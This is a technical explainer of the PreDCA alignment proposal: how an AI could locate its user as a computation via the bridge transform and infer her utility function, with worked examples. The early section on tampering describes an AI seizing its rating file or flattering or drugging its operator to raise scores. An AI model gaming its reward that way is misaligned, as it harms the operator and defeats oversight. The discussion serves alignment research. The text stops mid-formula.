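# PreDCA: how an AI could find its human user as a computation and infer that person's values

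## What the proposal is for and what it assumes

PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, is a proposal for how an advanced AI could learn what a person values and then act on it. It was set out in 2022 by Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want from them). The AI builds a picture of the world that includes itself, works out which beings in that world could have stopped it from coming into existence, picks out its human user among them, infers what that person was trying to achieve, and acts to achieve it. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation and described it as "hypothesized". Nobody has built it, and the case for it rests on definitions, some theorems about the underlying theory, conjectures and much informal argument.

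### The tampering problem

Most ways of teaching an AI what a person wants depend on a channel, such as a reward button, ratings or typed instructions, and the AI learns to do well according to the signals it receives. Suppose an operator, Alice, rates her AI's work from one to ten every evening. Doing good work would raise the rating, but taking over the file that stores the ratings, or flattering or drugging Alice until she types ten every night, would raise it too. A weak system can't manipulate the rating in these ways, so the channel looks harmless at first. A system that can find these methods and aims for a high rating has a reason to use them whenever they are easier than good work, a problem AI researchers call wireheading.

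PreDCA does not use this channel. It treats Alice's values only as a fact about the world, which the AI has to infer from her behavior, such as how she spends her time, what she buys, and what she makes an effort to avoid. The AI still gets its evidence through cameras and microphones, but its score depends on how well things go by Alice's actual values, so forging a recording of her would leave it less informed without raising its score.

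Altering Alice fails for a different reason. *PreDCA*, carado's written exposition of a talk by Kosoy, explains that the definition fixes the user as the person she was before the AI started. If the AI later persuades Alice to love paperclips, it still has to serve the values she had before it started.

Marcus Ogren, who discloses that Kosoy is his wife, wrote in a review posted under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the protocol gives the AI "an unhackable pointer to human values". For the two kinds of tampering just described, this is true by construction, provided that the definitions work as intended. But it doesn't guarantee that the pointer identifies the right person, or that the AI reads her behaviour correctly. Removing the channel also has a drawback. If Alice complains that the AI has misread her, the AI treats her complaint only as more evidence about what the earlier Alice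 valued, and may give it little weight if it is already confident.

### Where it came from

PreDCA grew out of the learning-theoretic agenda, a wider programme that Kosoy first described in 2018. The agenda aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that would let one prove, under stated assumptions, that a given AI design is aligned. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, published by Kosoy and Appel in late 2021, provides the part that PreDCA needs, a theory of agents that reason about the world without giving themselves a special place in it. Filan's April 2022 interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, covers that theory in fairly plain language.

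Kosoy published the protocol itself in 2022, as a short post on the forums where alignment researchers discuss their work, and then gave a recorded talk about it. carado wrote up the talk. Martín Soto then wrote a summary for readers who do not know the mathematics, along with a companion piece, *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*. The protocol got its new name in 2023, along with changes that a later section describes.

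The theory behind PreDCA has developed slowly. Kosoy reviewed *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year after it came out and reported that she had made little progress on its open problems, though she had not found new ones. Since then, she has recorded a lecture series on the agenda for the researchers she mentored in the winter of 2024. She has also published on the theory of learning, including a paper with Appel on decisions under the kind of uncertainty explained below. These papers are more relevant to PreDCA's foundations than to the protocol.

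### Programs, policies and scores

The protocol describes a person, an AI and a pocket calculator all as programs. A program is a fixed rule that turns an input into an output. For example, a calculator given 17 × 3 returns 51. An agent's input is its history, meaning everything it has seen and done so far, and its output is its next action.

A policy specifies what an agent would do after every possible history. Alice's policy for leaving home might be to take an umbrella when the sky is grey and leave it behind when the sky is blue. The policy covers grey skies even in a month that has none, so two people can behave identically all month and still have different policies. Inferring Alice's policy from her behaviour therefore requires inferring what she would have done in situations that never came up.

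A utility function, written U, assigns each outcome a score that an agent tries to raise. A loss function reverses the sign, so the agent tries to lower the score. The choice between them doesn't affect the agent's decisions, just as Alice picks the same route to work whether she ranks routes by minutes saved or by minutes wasted. Kosoy and Appel use losses because the notation is more convenient.

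### Simplicity, counted in bits

More than one explanation always fits the evidence. When Alice sees a wet street in the morning, she concludes that it rained, although a film crew with hoses would explain the water equally well. She chooses rain because it is the simpler explanation, and the AI in PreDCA also favors simpler explanations.

One thing is "simpler" than another if the shortest program that produces a full description of it has fewer bits (binary digits). A string that repeats "01" fifty times has a hundred digits, but a very short program can print it. A record of a hundred coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than the record itself, so it needs about a hundred bits. The length of the shortest program is called the Kolmogorov complexity, written K(U) for a utility function U.

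A simplicity prior then gives each hypothesis a starting weight that halves with every additional bit. A hypothesis that is ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. A gap of a hundred bits means a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, which takes a great deal of evidence to overcome.

PreDCA applies the same preference to utility functions. It has to, because for any behaviour there is a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour. A stone, for example, perfectly maximizes a function that rewards lying still. K(U) penalizes such contrived functions.

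### Uncertainty that has no single number

Alice knows the odds when she tosses a coin, but not the odds that a new contractor will close the road to her office. Economists call uncertainty with unknown odds Knightian uncertainty. The theory behind PreDCA represents it with a set of probability distributions, whereas ordinary (Bayesian) reasoning uses a single distribution.

Suppose the train always takes 40 minutes, while the bus takes 20 if the road is open and 80 if it is closed. Alice knows only that the chance of a closure is between 10% and 50%. If the chance is p, the bus takes 20 + 60p minutes on average, which is between 26 and 50. If she used the midpoint, 30%, she would expect the bus to take 38 minutes and would choose it. In the theory Kosoy calls infra-Bayesianism, she judges each option by the worst distribution in her set, so she counts the bus as 50 minutes and takes the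 train.

Kosoy told Filan that an agent should plan for the worst case in the set, rather than average over the set, because this gives it a guarantee. As long as the true odds lie somewhere in the set, its average result will be at least as good as the worst case it calculated. An agent that averages is back to using a single distribution, and if that distribution is wrong, it can lose more than it expected. They discussed an observer who sees one binary digit a day and has a good theory of the even-numbered days but none of the odd ones. Suppose the observer treats the odd days as fair coin tosses, when in fact two thirds of them come up zero. According to Kosoy, this error about the odd days can also keep the observer from learning the truth about the even days.

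PreDCA also needs this kind of uncertainty because the AI has to suppose that a program returned something other than what it does return, and then work out how the world would differ. It can do this only if its beliefs leave the program's output open.

### Hypotheses with and without a viewpoint

An AI learns from pixels and other signals, so the obvious hypothesis for it is a rule that predicts the next signal. Kosoy and Appel call this arrangement cartesian. The agent is separate from its environment, and the two exchange only actions and observations.

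The equations of physics describe fields and particles, not the pixels an AI receives from its camera. To get from the equations to pixels, the AI needs additional rules that specify where its camera is in the universe, how the state of the fields there becomes pixel values, and how its commands become movements. These bridge rules are long, and Kosoy and Appel think they probably take more bits to write down than the laws of physics.

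That conflicts with a preference for simplicity, because it makes the true hypothesis complicated. It also leads to strange beliefs. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera. The hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until every pixel goes black, and different physics afterwards, takes only slightly more bits to specify than ordinary physics, because "every pixel is black" is a short description when the hypothesis is written in terms of pixels. Described in terms of particles, a towel covering one particular camera is a hugely complicated event, and no physicist would propose a law of nature that depended on it. Bridge rules also make the AI vulnerable to hostile simulators, which a later section discusses.

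How much the additional length matters is open to dispute. Kosoy and Appel consider the objection that bridge rules cause an ideal learner only a modest number of wrong predictions, after which it predicts as well as any other learner. They reply that the harm to learners in practice can be far greater. For an agent that has to guess a password by trial and error, each further decimal digit adds only about 3.3 bits to the description of the task but multiplies the number of possible passwords by ten. They also note that a single wrong prediction can matter a great deal if it comes at the wrong moment. Both replies are fair criticisms of the cartesian approach, but they don't show that the alternative learns any faster. Kosoy and Appel say that they had not yet proved better learning guarantees for their own theory.

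Infra-Bayesian physicalism instead uses hypotheses that describe the world without singling out the AI or its viewpoint. Each hypothesis, written Θ, is a joint belief about the state of the physical world (a point in a space called Φ) and the outputs of all programs (a point in a space called Γ). The AI knows its own source code and locates itself by searching the described world for places where that code runs. It should expect to see whatever inputs the code receives there.

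PreDCA would be hard to state without this change. A cartesian hypothesis represents Alice as a pattern in the AI's pixels, whereas a physicalist one treats her and the AI as programs that the world runs, and the AI can examine her with the same tools it applies to itself. A physicalist hypothesis also includes a past in which the AI did not exist. PreDCA needs this because the AI finds its user by working out who could have prevented it from existing. That question makes no sense for a cartesian agent, which takes its own existence as an axiom.

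Physicalism also changes what an agent's values are about. A standard cartesian agent scores its own observations, so Alice and her AI have nothing in common to score. A physicalist agent scores the world by which programs run and what they output, whether or not it observes them. If Alice cares about malaria patients she will never meet, the AI can adopt that concern unchanged.

The theory has commitments of its own, some of them hard to accept. It treats a thing and a perfect simulation of it as equally real and equally valuable. Under its monotonicity principle, an agent can never prefer that a program not run, even one that amounts to a person in agony. In her review, Kosoy called the apparent clash between this principle and human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every solution she knew "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet".

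PreDCA also assumes that human behaviour reveals something close enough to a utility function to be worth acting on. Kosoy is unconvinced by the objection from behavioural economics that people are too irrational to have a utility function. In *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, Soto objects more generally that the plan is "betting everything on a specific mathematical formalization". Because its parts depend on one another, a flaw in any of them can make the whole plan fail.

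### The protocol in six steps

The rest of this report uses one example. Alice sits down at the keyboard in her office and starts the AI. Her colleague is working next door, and a cat is asleep beside the power cable.

1. The AI weighs hypotheses about the physical world and the outputs of programs together. Simple ones start with more weight, and the AI's observations shift the balance. One hypothesis describes an ordinary city with an ordinary office in it.

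2. Within each hypothesis the AI works out which programs the universe runs, by means of an operation called the bridge transform. In the office these include Alice, her colleague, the cat, the controller in the thermostat and the AI itself.

3. The AI checks which of these programs are agents and what each is after. It looks for a utility function that is simple and that the program serves much better than a random policy would. Alice should pass easily, and the cat should pass at a lower level of intelligence.

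4. Among the agents, the AI looks for its precursors, those that could have prevented it from existing by behaving differently. Alice could have left the start key alone. Her colleague could have cut the power, and the cat could have chewed through the cable. All of them count.

5. The AI sorts the precursors. If a hypothesis contains one that is clearly no human, animal or earlier AI, the AI discards the whole hypothesis, since it probably describes a simulation that someone set up to steer the AI. From the precursors in the remaining hypotheses it selects the user. The cat drops out because it falls outside the human range of intelligence, and the colleague because Alice, with her hands on the keyboard, has the closer causal connection to the AI.

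6. The AI takes the utility function of Alice as she was before she pressed the key, and chooses the policy that does best by it. Kosoy's first version combined the utility functions of all the human precursors, which would have given the colleague a say as well. She then suggested singling out the user, partly because "human precursors" might otherwise take in everyone who has ever lived.

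## Finding which programs the universe runs

A physical description of a brain or a chip doesn't specify which program it runs. The AI's hypotheses describe both matter and the outputs of programs, so it needs a rule that connects the two before it can look for Alice among the programs running in her office. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, this rule is the bridge transform. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had that program returned a different output.

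### What a hypothesis contains

Kosoy and Appel start from a finite list of programs and a finite set of symbols that each program can return. A point y of Γ assigns one output to every program on the list. With three programs that each return 0 or 1, Γ has eight points. One is true, and the other seven each contain at least one wrong output. Γ must include these false points because the AI doesn't know at the start which point is true, and because the test for whether a program is running depends on outputs that the program doesn't return. Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, lists questions that a point of Γ settles, such as what 7 × 9 is, whether 13,872,901,381 is prime, and how a particular person's neurons would respond to a particular set of sensations.

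Some programs never halt and so have no output, but a point of Γ assigns them one anyway. Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel thought about this at first and then realized that it did no harm. No physical event can ever contradict the assigned output, so the AI stays uncertain about it forever.

Φ is the set of possible states of the physical world, where a "state" is the world's whole history rather than a single moment. Each hypothesis has its own Φ. One hypothesis might describe Alice's office in terms of desks and people, another in terms of atoms. In toy examples, Φ can be just the possible histories of a grid of black and white cells.

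Formally, a hypothesis Θ is a set of weightings. Each weighting assigns a nonnegative number to every pair (y, x), where y is an output assignment and x is a physical state. A weighting is like a probability distribution, except that its numbers can add up to less than one. Whenever Θ contains a weighting, it also contains every smaller version of it, including the one that is zero everywhere. The worked case below relies on this property.

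Θ is useful because of the links it contains between y and x. Suppose Alice starts a program whose result the AI doesn't know. The AI is uncertain about both the output and the digit that will appear on the screen, but it can be sure that the two will match. Kosoy told Filan that the scheme would not work without such links. The AI starts with hypotheses that contain all sorts of links, or none, and its observations change how much weight it gives each one, so nobody has to write the links in by hand.

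### The test for a running program

A program that checks whether 2<sup>82,589,933</sup> − 1 is prime returns TRUE, because the number is prime. If a computer is running the program and it had returned FALSE instead, the screen would show a different word, and anyone reading it would react differently. If no computer is running the program and nothing else depends on the answer, the world would look the same had the answer been FALSE. The universe runs the program in the first case, but need not in the second.

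The AI finds itself in the same way. Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent supposes first that its source code, given "red room" as input, raises the left hand, and then that it raises the right. If the physical world differs between the two suppositions, the code is running on that input somewhere in that world, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

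The theory expresses the test mathematically by attaching to each physical state a set α, which contains the assignments of outputs to programs that the physical facts leave open. Ogren illustrates this with 7 × 9. If every member of α makes the product 63, the physical facts determine the answer, and the universe runs the calculation. If one member makes it 16 and another 42, nothing physical can depend on the answer. In that case, nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

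The universe can also run a program only in part. For example, a program with three possible outputs might affect the world only through whether it returns 0. If it returns something else, α still contains both of the other outputs. The world can also contain a fact about a pair of programs without containing either output. For instance, an alarm might ring whenever two programs disagree, and Φ might record only the alarm. If the alarm is silent, α contains the assignment in which both programs return 0 and the one in which both return 1.

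### The definition

For a hypothesis Θ over Γ×Φ, the bridge transform Br(Θ) is a set of weightings over triples (y, α, x). As before, y assigns outputs to programs and x is a physical state, while α is a subset of Γ. Write 2<sup>Γ</sup> for the collection of all subsets of Γ, and elΓ for the pairs (y, α) in which y belongs to α. Kosoy and Appel define the transform as follows. A weighting θ belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if

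1. supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ, and
2. for every function s: Γ → Γ, pr<sub>Γ×Φ</sub> χ<sub>elΓ×Φ</sub> (s × id<sub>2<sup>Γ</sup>×Φ</sub>)<sub>∗</sub> θ ∈ Θ.

The first condition requires y to be in α for every triple with positive weight. Since y is the truth about the programs, the physical facts can't rule it out.

We can read the second condition from right to left, starting with any rule s that replaces output assignments with other output assignments. We apply s to the y in each triple and leave α and x unchanged. Then we delete every triple whose new y falls outside its α (the χ step) and drop α from the remaining triples (the pr step). The result is a weighting over pairs of an assignment and a physical state, and it must belong to Θ for every s. If α really lists what the physical facts leave open, we can swap the true outputs for any others in α, keep the physical world as it is, and still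 have something consistent with the hypothesis. If the swap produces something outside Θ, α was too large.

The smallest interesting case has one program, which returns 0 or 1, and one physical bit, so Γ and Φ are both {0, 1}. Under the first hypothesis, the bit always equals the output, as when a lamp displays the result. Under the second, the bit is 0 whatever the output, as when the lamp is unplugged. Neither hypothesis restricts the output. The table puts all the weight on a single triple in which the output and the bit are both 0, then applies the rule that sets every output to 1.

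| Hypothesis | Candidate α | Result of setting the output to 1 | Does Br(Θ) allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit equals output | {0, 1} | Output 1 with bit 0, which Θ forbids | No |
| Bit equals output | {0} | Deleted, because 1 is not in α | Yes |
| Bit is always 0 | {0, 1} | Output 1 with bit 0, which Θ permits | Yes |
| Bit is always 0 | {0} | Deleted, because 1 is not in α | Yes |

In the second and fourth rows, the deletion leaves the weighting that is zero everywhere, which every hypothesis contains. The remaining rules for s change nothing, since they either leave the output at 0 or set it to 1. With the working lamp, α = {0, 1} is impossible, even with a small weight, so the universe runs the program. With the unplugged lamp, both values of α remain possible, so the program may or may not be running.

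As the last row shows, the transform can establish that the universe runs a program but never that it doesn't, because Φ might be only a coarse description. An unplugged lamp doesn't rule out a second device behind the wall that runs the same program, or a finer layer of physics that depends on that program. The monotonicity principle, discussed in a later section, follows from this asymmetry.

### Noise and missing detail

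Real evidence about a program is often noisy. Suppose the lamp is on 90% of the time when the output is 1, and 30% of the time when it is 0. The two distributions overlap by 40%, because both give at least 30% to "on" and at least 10% to "off". Kosoy and Appel prove that for one program with two outputs, and complete uncertainty about which it returns, the overlap is the highest possible probability that the program isn't running. Here, the universe runs the program with probability at least 60%. This lower bound would be zero if the distributions were identical and 100% if they didn't overlap.

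The answer also depends on how much detail Φ contains. For example, a lamp might show the program's output if a fair coin lands heads and the opposite if it lands tails. The lamp is then on half the time whatever the output is, so if Φ records only the lamp, the program need not be running. If Φ also records the coin, the lamp and coin together reveal the output, so the program must be running. Adding detail to Φ can therefore reveal more running programs. It reveals nothing if one could fill in the detail from the poorer description without knowing any program's output, as with the colour of the lampshade. The coin matters because, given the state of the lamp, how the coin landed depends on the program's output.

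The AI applies the transform within each hypothesis, discards the physical states, and then combines the results using the prior weights. It can't merge the hypotheses first, because that can lose information about which programs run. In the coin example, suppose the lamp matches the program's output under one hypothesis and shows the opposite under another. Each hypothesis implies that the program runs, but an equal mixture of the two loses that information.

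### Why ordinary probability fails

The definition makes sense only for a believer who has Knightian uncertainty about the outputs. Kosoy explains that under an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, nearly every program counts as running.

The unplugged lamp shows why. Suppose the AI uses a single probability distribution in which the output is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the bit is always 0. Intuitively, the program has no effect on anything, so α = {0, 1} ought to be acceptable. But the rule that sets every output to 1 moves all of the weight to "output 1, bit 0". The hypothesis gives that pair only half, so the result lies outside Θ and the test fails. Any weighting in Br(Θ) that adds up to one must therefore give α = {0, 1} no weight. Weightings that add up to less than one can give it some weight, but at most a half. The test was supposed to detect a link between the output and the lamp, but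 with a single distribution it can also fail because the AI assigns definite probabilities to the outputs.

Certainty makes the problem even worse. If the AI is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, a world in which the sum is 5 contradicts its hypothesis regardless of the physical facts, so the universe always counts as running 2 + 2. With Knightian uncertainty, Θ contains distributions that favour each output to different degrees, up to certainty. Moving probability from one output to another then gives a distribution that is also in Θ, unless a physical fact rules it out.

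The same problem affects the AI's choices. To evaluate an action, the AI supposes that its own program returns that action and keeps only the weightings consistent with this. If it were already certain that it would do something else, only the zero weighting would remain. That weighting gives an expected loss of zero, so the AI would give a perfect score to an action it was certain not to take. Kosoy concludes that an agent needs Knightian uncertainty about its own future behaviour as well as about other programs.

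### What the test counts as running

Soto objects in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* that the test finds every program whose output the universe has information about, including some that it doesn't run. He describes two programs, one searching for a proof that a formal system is inconsistent and the other for a model showing that it is consistent. At most one can succeed. If a computer runs only the first, a change in the second program's output would still require a change in the first one's, and therefore a change on the screen, so the test counts both as running. Soto adds that the same problem arises for programs known to halt.

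The definition supports him. If program B always returns the opposite of program A, and the lamp shows A's output, then the lamp also determines B's output, and α can contain only one assignment. The prime number example has the same weakness. If somebody has proved the number prime with a different algorithm, that proof alone makes the first algorithm count as running, because the two always agree.

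This seems to be built into the theory. Kosoy and Appel prove that when some programs' outputs are functions of others', one can leave out the dependent programs, apply the transform, and then work out their outputs, with the same result as including them from the start. Soto doubts that a patch could remove this feature without substantially changing the framework. One limit on the harm is that the transform can't count a program as running based on information that the world doesn't contain. For example, a record of Alice's name doesn't make her whole mind count as running, since it leaves nearly all of her possible responses open. But a family of programs will often fit the same physical facts, and the bridge transform gives the AI no reason to prefer the one that an engineer would find in the hardware. The AI has to make that choice in the later steps of the protocol.

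The theory also doesn't represent how many times the universe runs a program on a given input, only whether it runs. Kosoy defended this to Filan by arguing that copies are hard to count. Two servers that run the same AI look like two copies, whether they are in separate rooms or side by side. But she sees no principled way to decide whether one server counts as two copies if it computes every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays, or if it has thicker wires. Only exact duplicates merge, so two patients with different lives still count separately because their programs or inputs differ. Soto replies that even if she is right about the metaphysics, people have moral intuitions about numbers of copies, and the AI may misread a user whose values depend on a quantity its theory can't represent.

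Kosoy and Appel raise a third difficulty themselves. If Θ treats a mathematical fact as certain, then that fact is manifest in every physical state that Θ allows. But Θ is the AI's belief, so which programs the universe runs would be a matter of opinion. They tentatively answer that the AI is part of the universe, so once it has learned the fact, something physical records it, and anyone else who knows how the AI reasons should agree. They have not proved this. A proof would be useful for PreDCA, because Alice and her AI can't pursue the same goal if they disagree about which programs are running.

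### Scoring the world by its programs

The transform also determines what the AI's values can be about. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so a score for physical states under one hypothesis doesn't automatically apply under another. Applying a score written for desks and people to a hypothesis about quantum fields would require a bridge rule to translate between them, with all the problems bridge rules cause. The pair (y, α) means the same thing under every hypothesis, so Kosoy and Appel define a loss function L on elΓ. Given the programs' outputs and which of these facts the physical world depends on, L returns a number for the AI to minimize.

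Suppose Alice cares about her brother, who lives abroad. Part of a loss function for her might take the program that represents him and an input that describes a good meal among friends. It could give a loss of 0 if every member of α agrees on how he responds, meaning that the universe runs him on that input, and 1 otherwise. This loss doesn't depend on what the AI's camera records, so if the AI can help him, it has a reason to do so even if it will never receive news of him, because helping lowers the expected loss. Kosoy told Filan that one can also treat a whole society as a program, made up of people and their interactions, and prefer some kinds of society to others.

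Objects require more work, because a paperclip isn't usually thought of as a program. Kosoy's approach is to choose a theory of physics in which one can define "paperclip" and to value the running of that theory on histories that contain many paperclips. The choice of theory is part of the definition of the goal, because definitions based on different theories may cover the same objects in our universe but different objects in another. Kosoy and Appel work out the details for cellular automata, where a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its neighbours, but leave open what to do when the chosen physics involves chance.

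An AI with such values has a reason to be careful about what it calculates. If it predicts every detail of how a person would respond to torture, it has run that person being tortured, and this is just as real inside the AI as it would be outside. Ogren points out that the AI can often avoid this by establishing only that the person would find the experience unbearable, which rules out many possible responses without determining the exact one. The original theory can't express a preference against running a program, so this caution requires the revised version that Ogren describes.

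To score a policy, the AI takes the combined output of the bridge transform and keeps only the weightings in which its own program follows the policy. The score is the largest expected loss among those weightings.

One refinement deals with false memories, which somebody could give the AI by running its code on a made-up history. If the AI were responsible for what it did in every such simulation, it could never rely on its memory, and so could never learn. Kosoy and Appel make it responsible only for histories that the universe ran from the beginning, step by step, with the actions the AI would really have taken. Sleep doesn't break such a history, because only the sequence of observations and actions matters. A similar condition requires the computer that the AI uses for its calculations to have returned correct results. Their definition of this is tentative, and they expect to justify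 it only once they can prove that agents which use it learn well.

### What is proved

The theorems in the 2021 article mostly concern finite sets. For these, Kosoy and Appel prove that the transform always exists and that forgetting α gives back the original hypothesis. The proof of the second claim uses the extreme case where α contains only y, so that every program runs, which the definition always permits. Proposition 2.8 shows that treating α itself as the physical state and applying the transform again gives the same facts about running programs. Kosoy and Appel also prove that a more precise hypothesis never leads to a less precise answer, and a companion appendix contains results on moving some of the programs from Γ into the physical state.

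Other results compare the theory with the older, cartesian one. In an ordinary cartesian problem, the transform marks exactly the histories that occur as running, and a selfish agent expects the same loss as under the usual calculation. When the environment contains a computer, this holds only if the programs on it are unrelated to the agent's own code. The two theories disagree when an agent simulates itself, because the newer one implies that the agent should expect to experience the simulation.

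At least one result for finite sets, that the transform always changes continuously with the hypothesis, fails for infinite sets. Suppose a needle points to 0 if a program returns 0, and to a slightly higher number if it returns 1. However small the gap between the two numbers, the needle's position reveals the output, so the program must be running. When the gap reaches zero, the position no longer reveals the output and the program need not be running, so the transform jumps. Kosoy and Appel think a weaker form of continuity still holds.

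Quantum physics poses a separate problem, since a set of definite states better suits a classical universe. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that she had a construction for the quantum case, in which each measurable quantity follows its usual quantum probabilities and the correlations between quantities are left with Knightian uncertainty. She believed that the bridge transform would then recover the standard predictions, but had worked out the details only in simple special cases.

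None of the theorems shows that this is the only reasonable definition, or even the best one. Ogren presents a second, "conservative" bridge transform, which lets the AI conclude that a program is not running. It lacks one of the properties above, because a more precise belief can introduce a possibility that a vaguer one excluded. If, under the AI's hypothesis, a program's output is uncertain and no physical fact depends on it, the AI concludes that the program isn't running. If the AI then becomes certain of the output, it concludes that the program is running. Ogren suggests looking for a list of properties that only one transform could satisfy, but nobody has found one. It is also unknown how much computation either version would take. Even ten programs with two outputs each give 1,024 assignments and 2<sup>1,024</sup> possible sets α, so a practical AI could not check every set individually.

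## Telling whether a program is an agent and what it wants

The bridge transform gives the AI a very long list of running programs that includes Alice, the thermostat controller and every sum her calculator has done. Kosoy treats finding the agents on this list and working out what they want as a single problem. If a program serves some simple goal far better than chance would, that is evidence that the program is an agent, and the goal is the best guess at what it wants.

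### Measuring how well a program serves a goal

Take a program H and a utility function U. Write H* for the policy that H actually follows and ⌈H⌉ for the boundary across which its inputs and outputs pass. U(⌈H⌉, π) is the utility the world would have if a program inside that boundary followed the policy π instead. Finally, let ξ be a probability distribution from which we draw policies at random. The intelligence measure in *PreDCA*, with the logarithm taken in base 2 so that the unit is the bit, is

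g(H|U) = −log<sub>2</sub> Pr<sub>π∼ξ</sub>[U(⌈H⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈H⌉, H*)].

The probability in this formula is the chance that a random policy does at least as well as H, judged by U. If half of all random policies do, g is 1 bit, and if only one in 1,024 does, g is 10 bits. carado's verbal explanation reverses the inequality by describing the chance that a random policy does worse. That would give a nearly perfect agent a g close to zero, so the formula is the version to use.

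The definition uses a probability rather than the utility itself because utility functions have no common unit. A score of 50 under one utility function can't be compared with a score of 3 under another, but "one random policy in a thousand does this well" means the same under both. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's older measure of intelligence is a policy's expected reward under a simplicity prior. Kosoy objects in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that this measure takes the agent's reward as given, and that no theorem limits how much the result changes with the programming language used to define the prior.

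A high g is not enough to make something an agent, since even a stone gets one from a function contrived to fit it. The protocol therefore scores each pair of a program and a utility function by g(H|U) − K(U). To infer what H wants, it uses the rule

Pr[U] ∝ 2<sup>−K(U)</sup> / Pr<sub>π∼ξ</sub>[U(⌈H⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈H⌉, H*)],

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing by that chance is the same as multiplying by 2<sup>g</sup>, so the probability of U is proportional to 2 raised to the power g − K(U). Each additional bit of score doubles the probability that U is what the program wants. The same score also tells the AI how much of an agent the program is.

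Kosoy and Appel had already defined g in their article on infra-Bayesian physicalism, to rate the source code of an AI whose loss function is known. They hold the loss function fixed and compare programs, whereas PreDCA holds the program fixed and compares utility functions. Because they use loss instead of utility, their inequality is reversed, and they count the random policies whose loss is no greater than the agent's. Their formula also includes the source code explicitly, for two reasons. A goal such as "my own happiness" refers to whichever program has it, unlike "Alice's happiness", and an agent is rated only on histories in which its own code has actually run.

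Kosoy and Appel's version has no perfect agent. The standard ideal in this field is AIXI, Hutter's model of an agent that considers every computable environment and plans optimally. No computer can run AIXI, so it can't be an agent in the physicalist theory, which requires agents to be programs. Kosoy and Appel expect that agents with any finite g exist, since a program can read its own source code and search for a nearly optimal policy. They had not proved this, because the proof requires extending the theory to an unlimited span of time.

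### Ten choices between red and blue

Suppose Alice chooses ten times between a red mug and a blue one, and takes the red one every time except the fourth. There are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 ways to make these choices, and we assume for now that ξ gives each the same probability. Suppose also that the utility function "pick red", which counts the red mugs she takes, takes 5 bits to specify.

Eleven of the 1,024 policies do at least as well as Alice's by this function. Ten of them, including hers, pick exactly nine red mugs, and the other picks ten. So g = log<sub>2</sub>(1,024/11), or about 6.5, and the score is about 1.5. The table compares this explanation of her behaviour with two others.

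| Utility function | Policies that do at least as well | g | K(U) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick red | 11 | 6.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Make exactly these ten choices | 1 | 10 | at least 10 | at most 0 |
| Pick blue | 1,023 | about 0 | 5 | about −5 |

"Make exactly these ten choices" fits Alice perfectly, but listing the choices one at a time takes at least ten bits, which cancels its advantage. By the rule above, "pick red" is about three times as probable as the list and 93 times as probable as "pick blue".

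A shorter rival comes much closer to "pick red". "Pick red, except on the fourth turn" also fits perfectly, so its g is 10. It uses the 5 bits of "pick red", about 3.3 bits to specify which of the ten turns is the exception, and however many bits the language needs for "except". If "except" needed no bits, the score would be about 1.7, slightly more than "pick red" gets. "Pick red" wins only because "except" does need some, so in an example this small, the conclusion that Alice made a slip on the fourth turn, rather than wanting a blue mug just then, depends on a detail of the language.

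### Which random policies to compare with

In a comment on carado's post, a reader asked which distribution over policies the formula uses. The reader argued that if it is uniform, giving every policy the same probability, the AI will conclude that a person's utility function is "act exactly like this person" once the number of choices exceeds the number of bits needed to specify her brain.

Suppose Alice makes 10,000 choices and picks red 90% of the time, and that 1,000 bits are enough to specify all her choices. Only one policy in 2<sup>10,000</sup> matches her exactly, so "act exactly like Alice" has a g of 10,000 and a score of 9,000. About 2<sup>4,684</sup> policies pick red at least 9,000 times, so "pick red" has a g of about 5,316 and a score of about 5,300. The contrived function "act exactly like Alice" scores about 3,700 bits higher, so the rule makes it about 2<sup>3,700</sup>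 times as probable. An AI that accepted this answer would learn nothing about what Alice is trying to achieve, because everything she does is perfect by that standard.

The objection works against a uniform distribution, but carado's post doesn't specify which distribution ξ is. Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior for the policies as well as for the hypotheses, so a policy that takes n bits to describe has a weight of about 2<sup>−n</sup>. Alice's policy takes about 1,000 bits to describe, so its weight is about 2<sup>−1,000</sup>. A random policy has at least that chance of doing as well as hers, whatever the utility function, because it could be her policy. Her g therefore can't exceed about 1,000.

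| Utility function | K(U) | Score, uniform policies | Highest g, simple policies favoured | Highest score, simple policies favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act exactly like Alice | 1,000 | 9,000 | about 1,000 | about 0 |
| Pick red | 5 | 5,300 | about 5 | about 0 |

The contrived function no longer wins, because describing Alice inside a utility function takes about as many bits as describing her policy. But the goal "pick red" no longer scores well either, because "always pick red" is a very short policy that achieves it better than Alice does, and a simplicity prior will produce that policy about once in 32 draws. This seems right, since it takes no intelligence to always pick the red mug. The thermostat controller also can't score as highly intelligent, because its g can't exceed the length of the short rule it follows. To score well under a simplicity prior, a program needs a goal that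 is easy to state but that only complicated policies can achieve.

### Goals that are easy to state and hard to achieve

Kosoy's 2023 version of the measure builds on this idea. She calls it the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. In place of the chance that a random policy does as well, it uses the length of the shortest policy that does as well. When the agent's prior beliefs are known, the ADAM score of a policy π is

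max<sub>U</sub> ( min{K(π′) : π′ does at least as well as π by U} − K(U) ).

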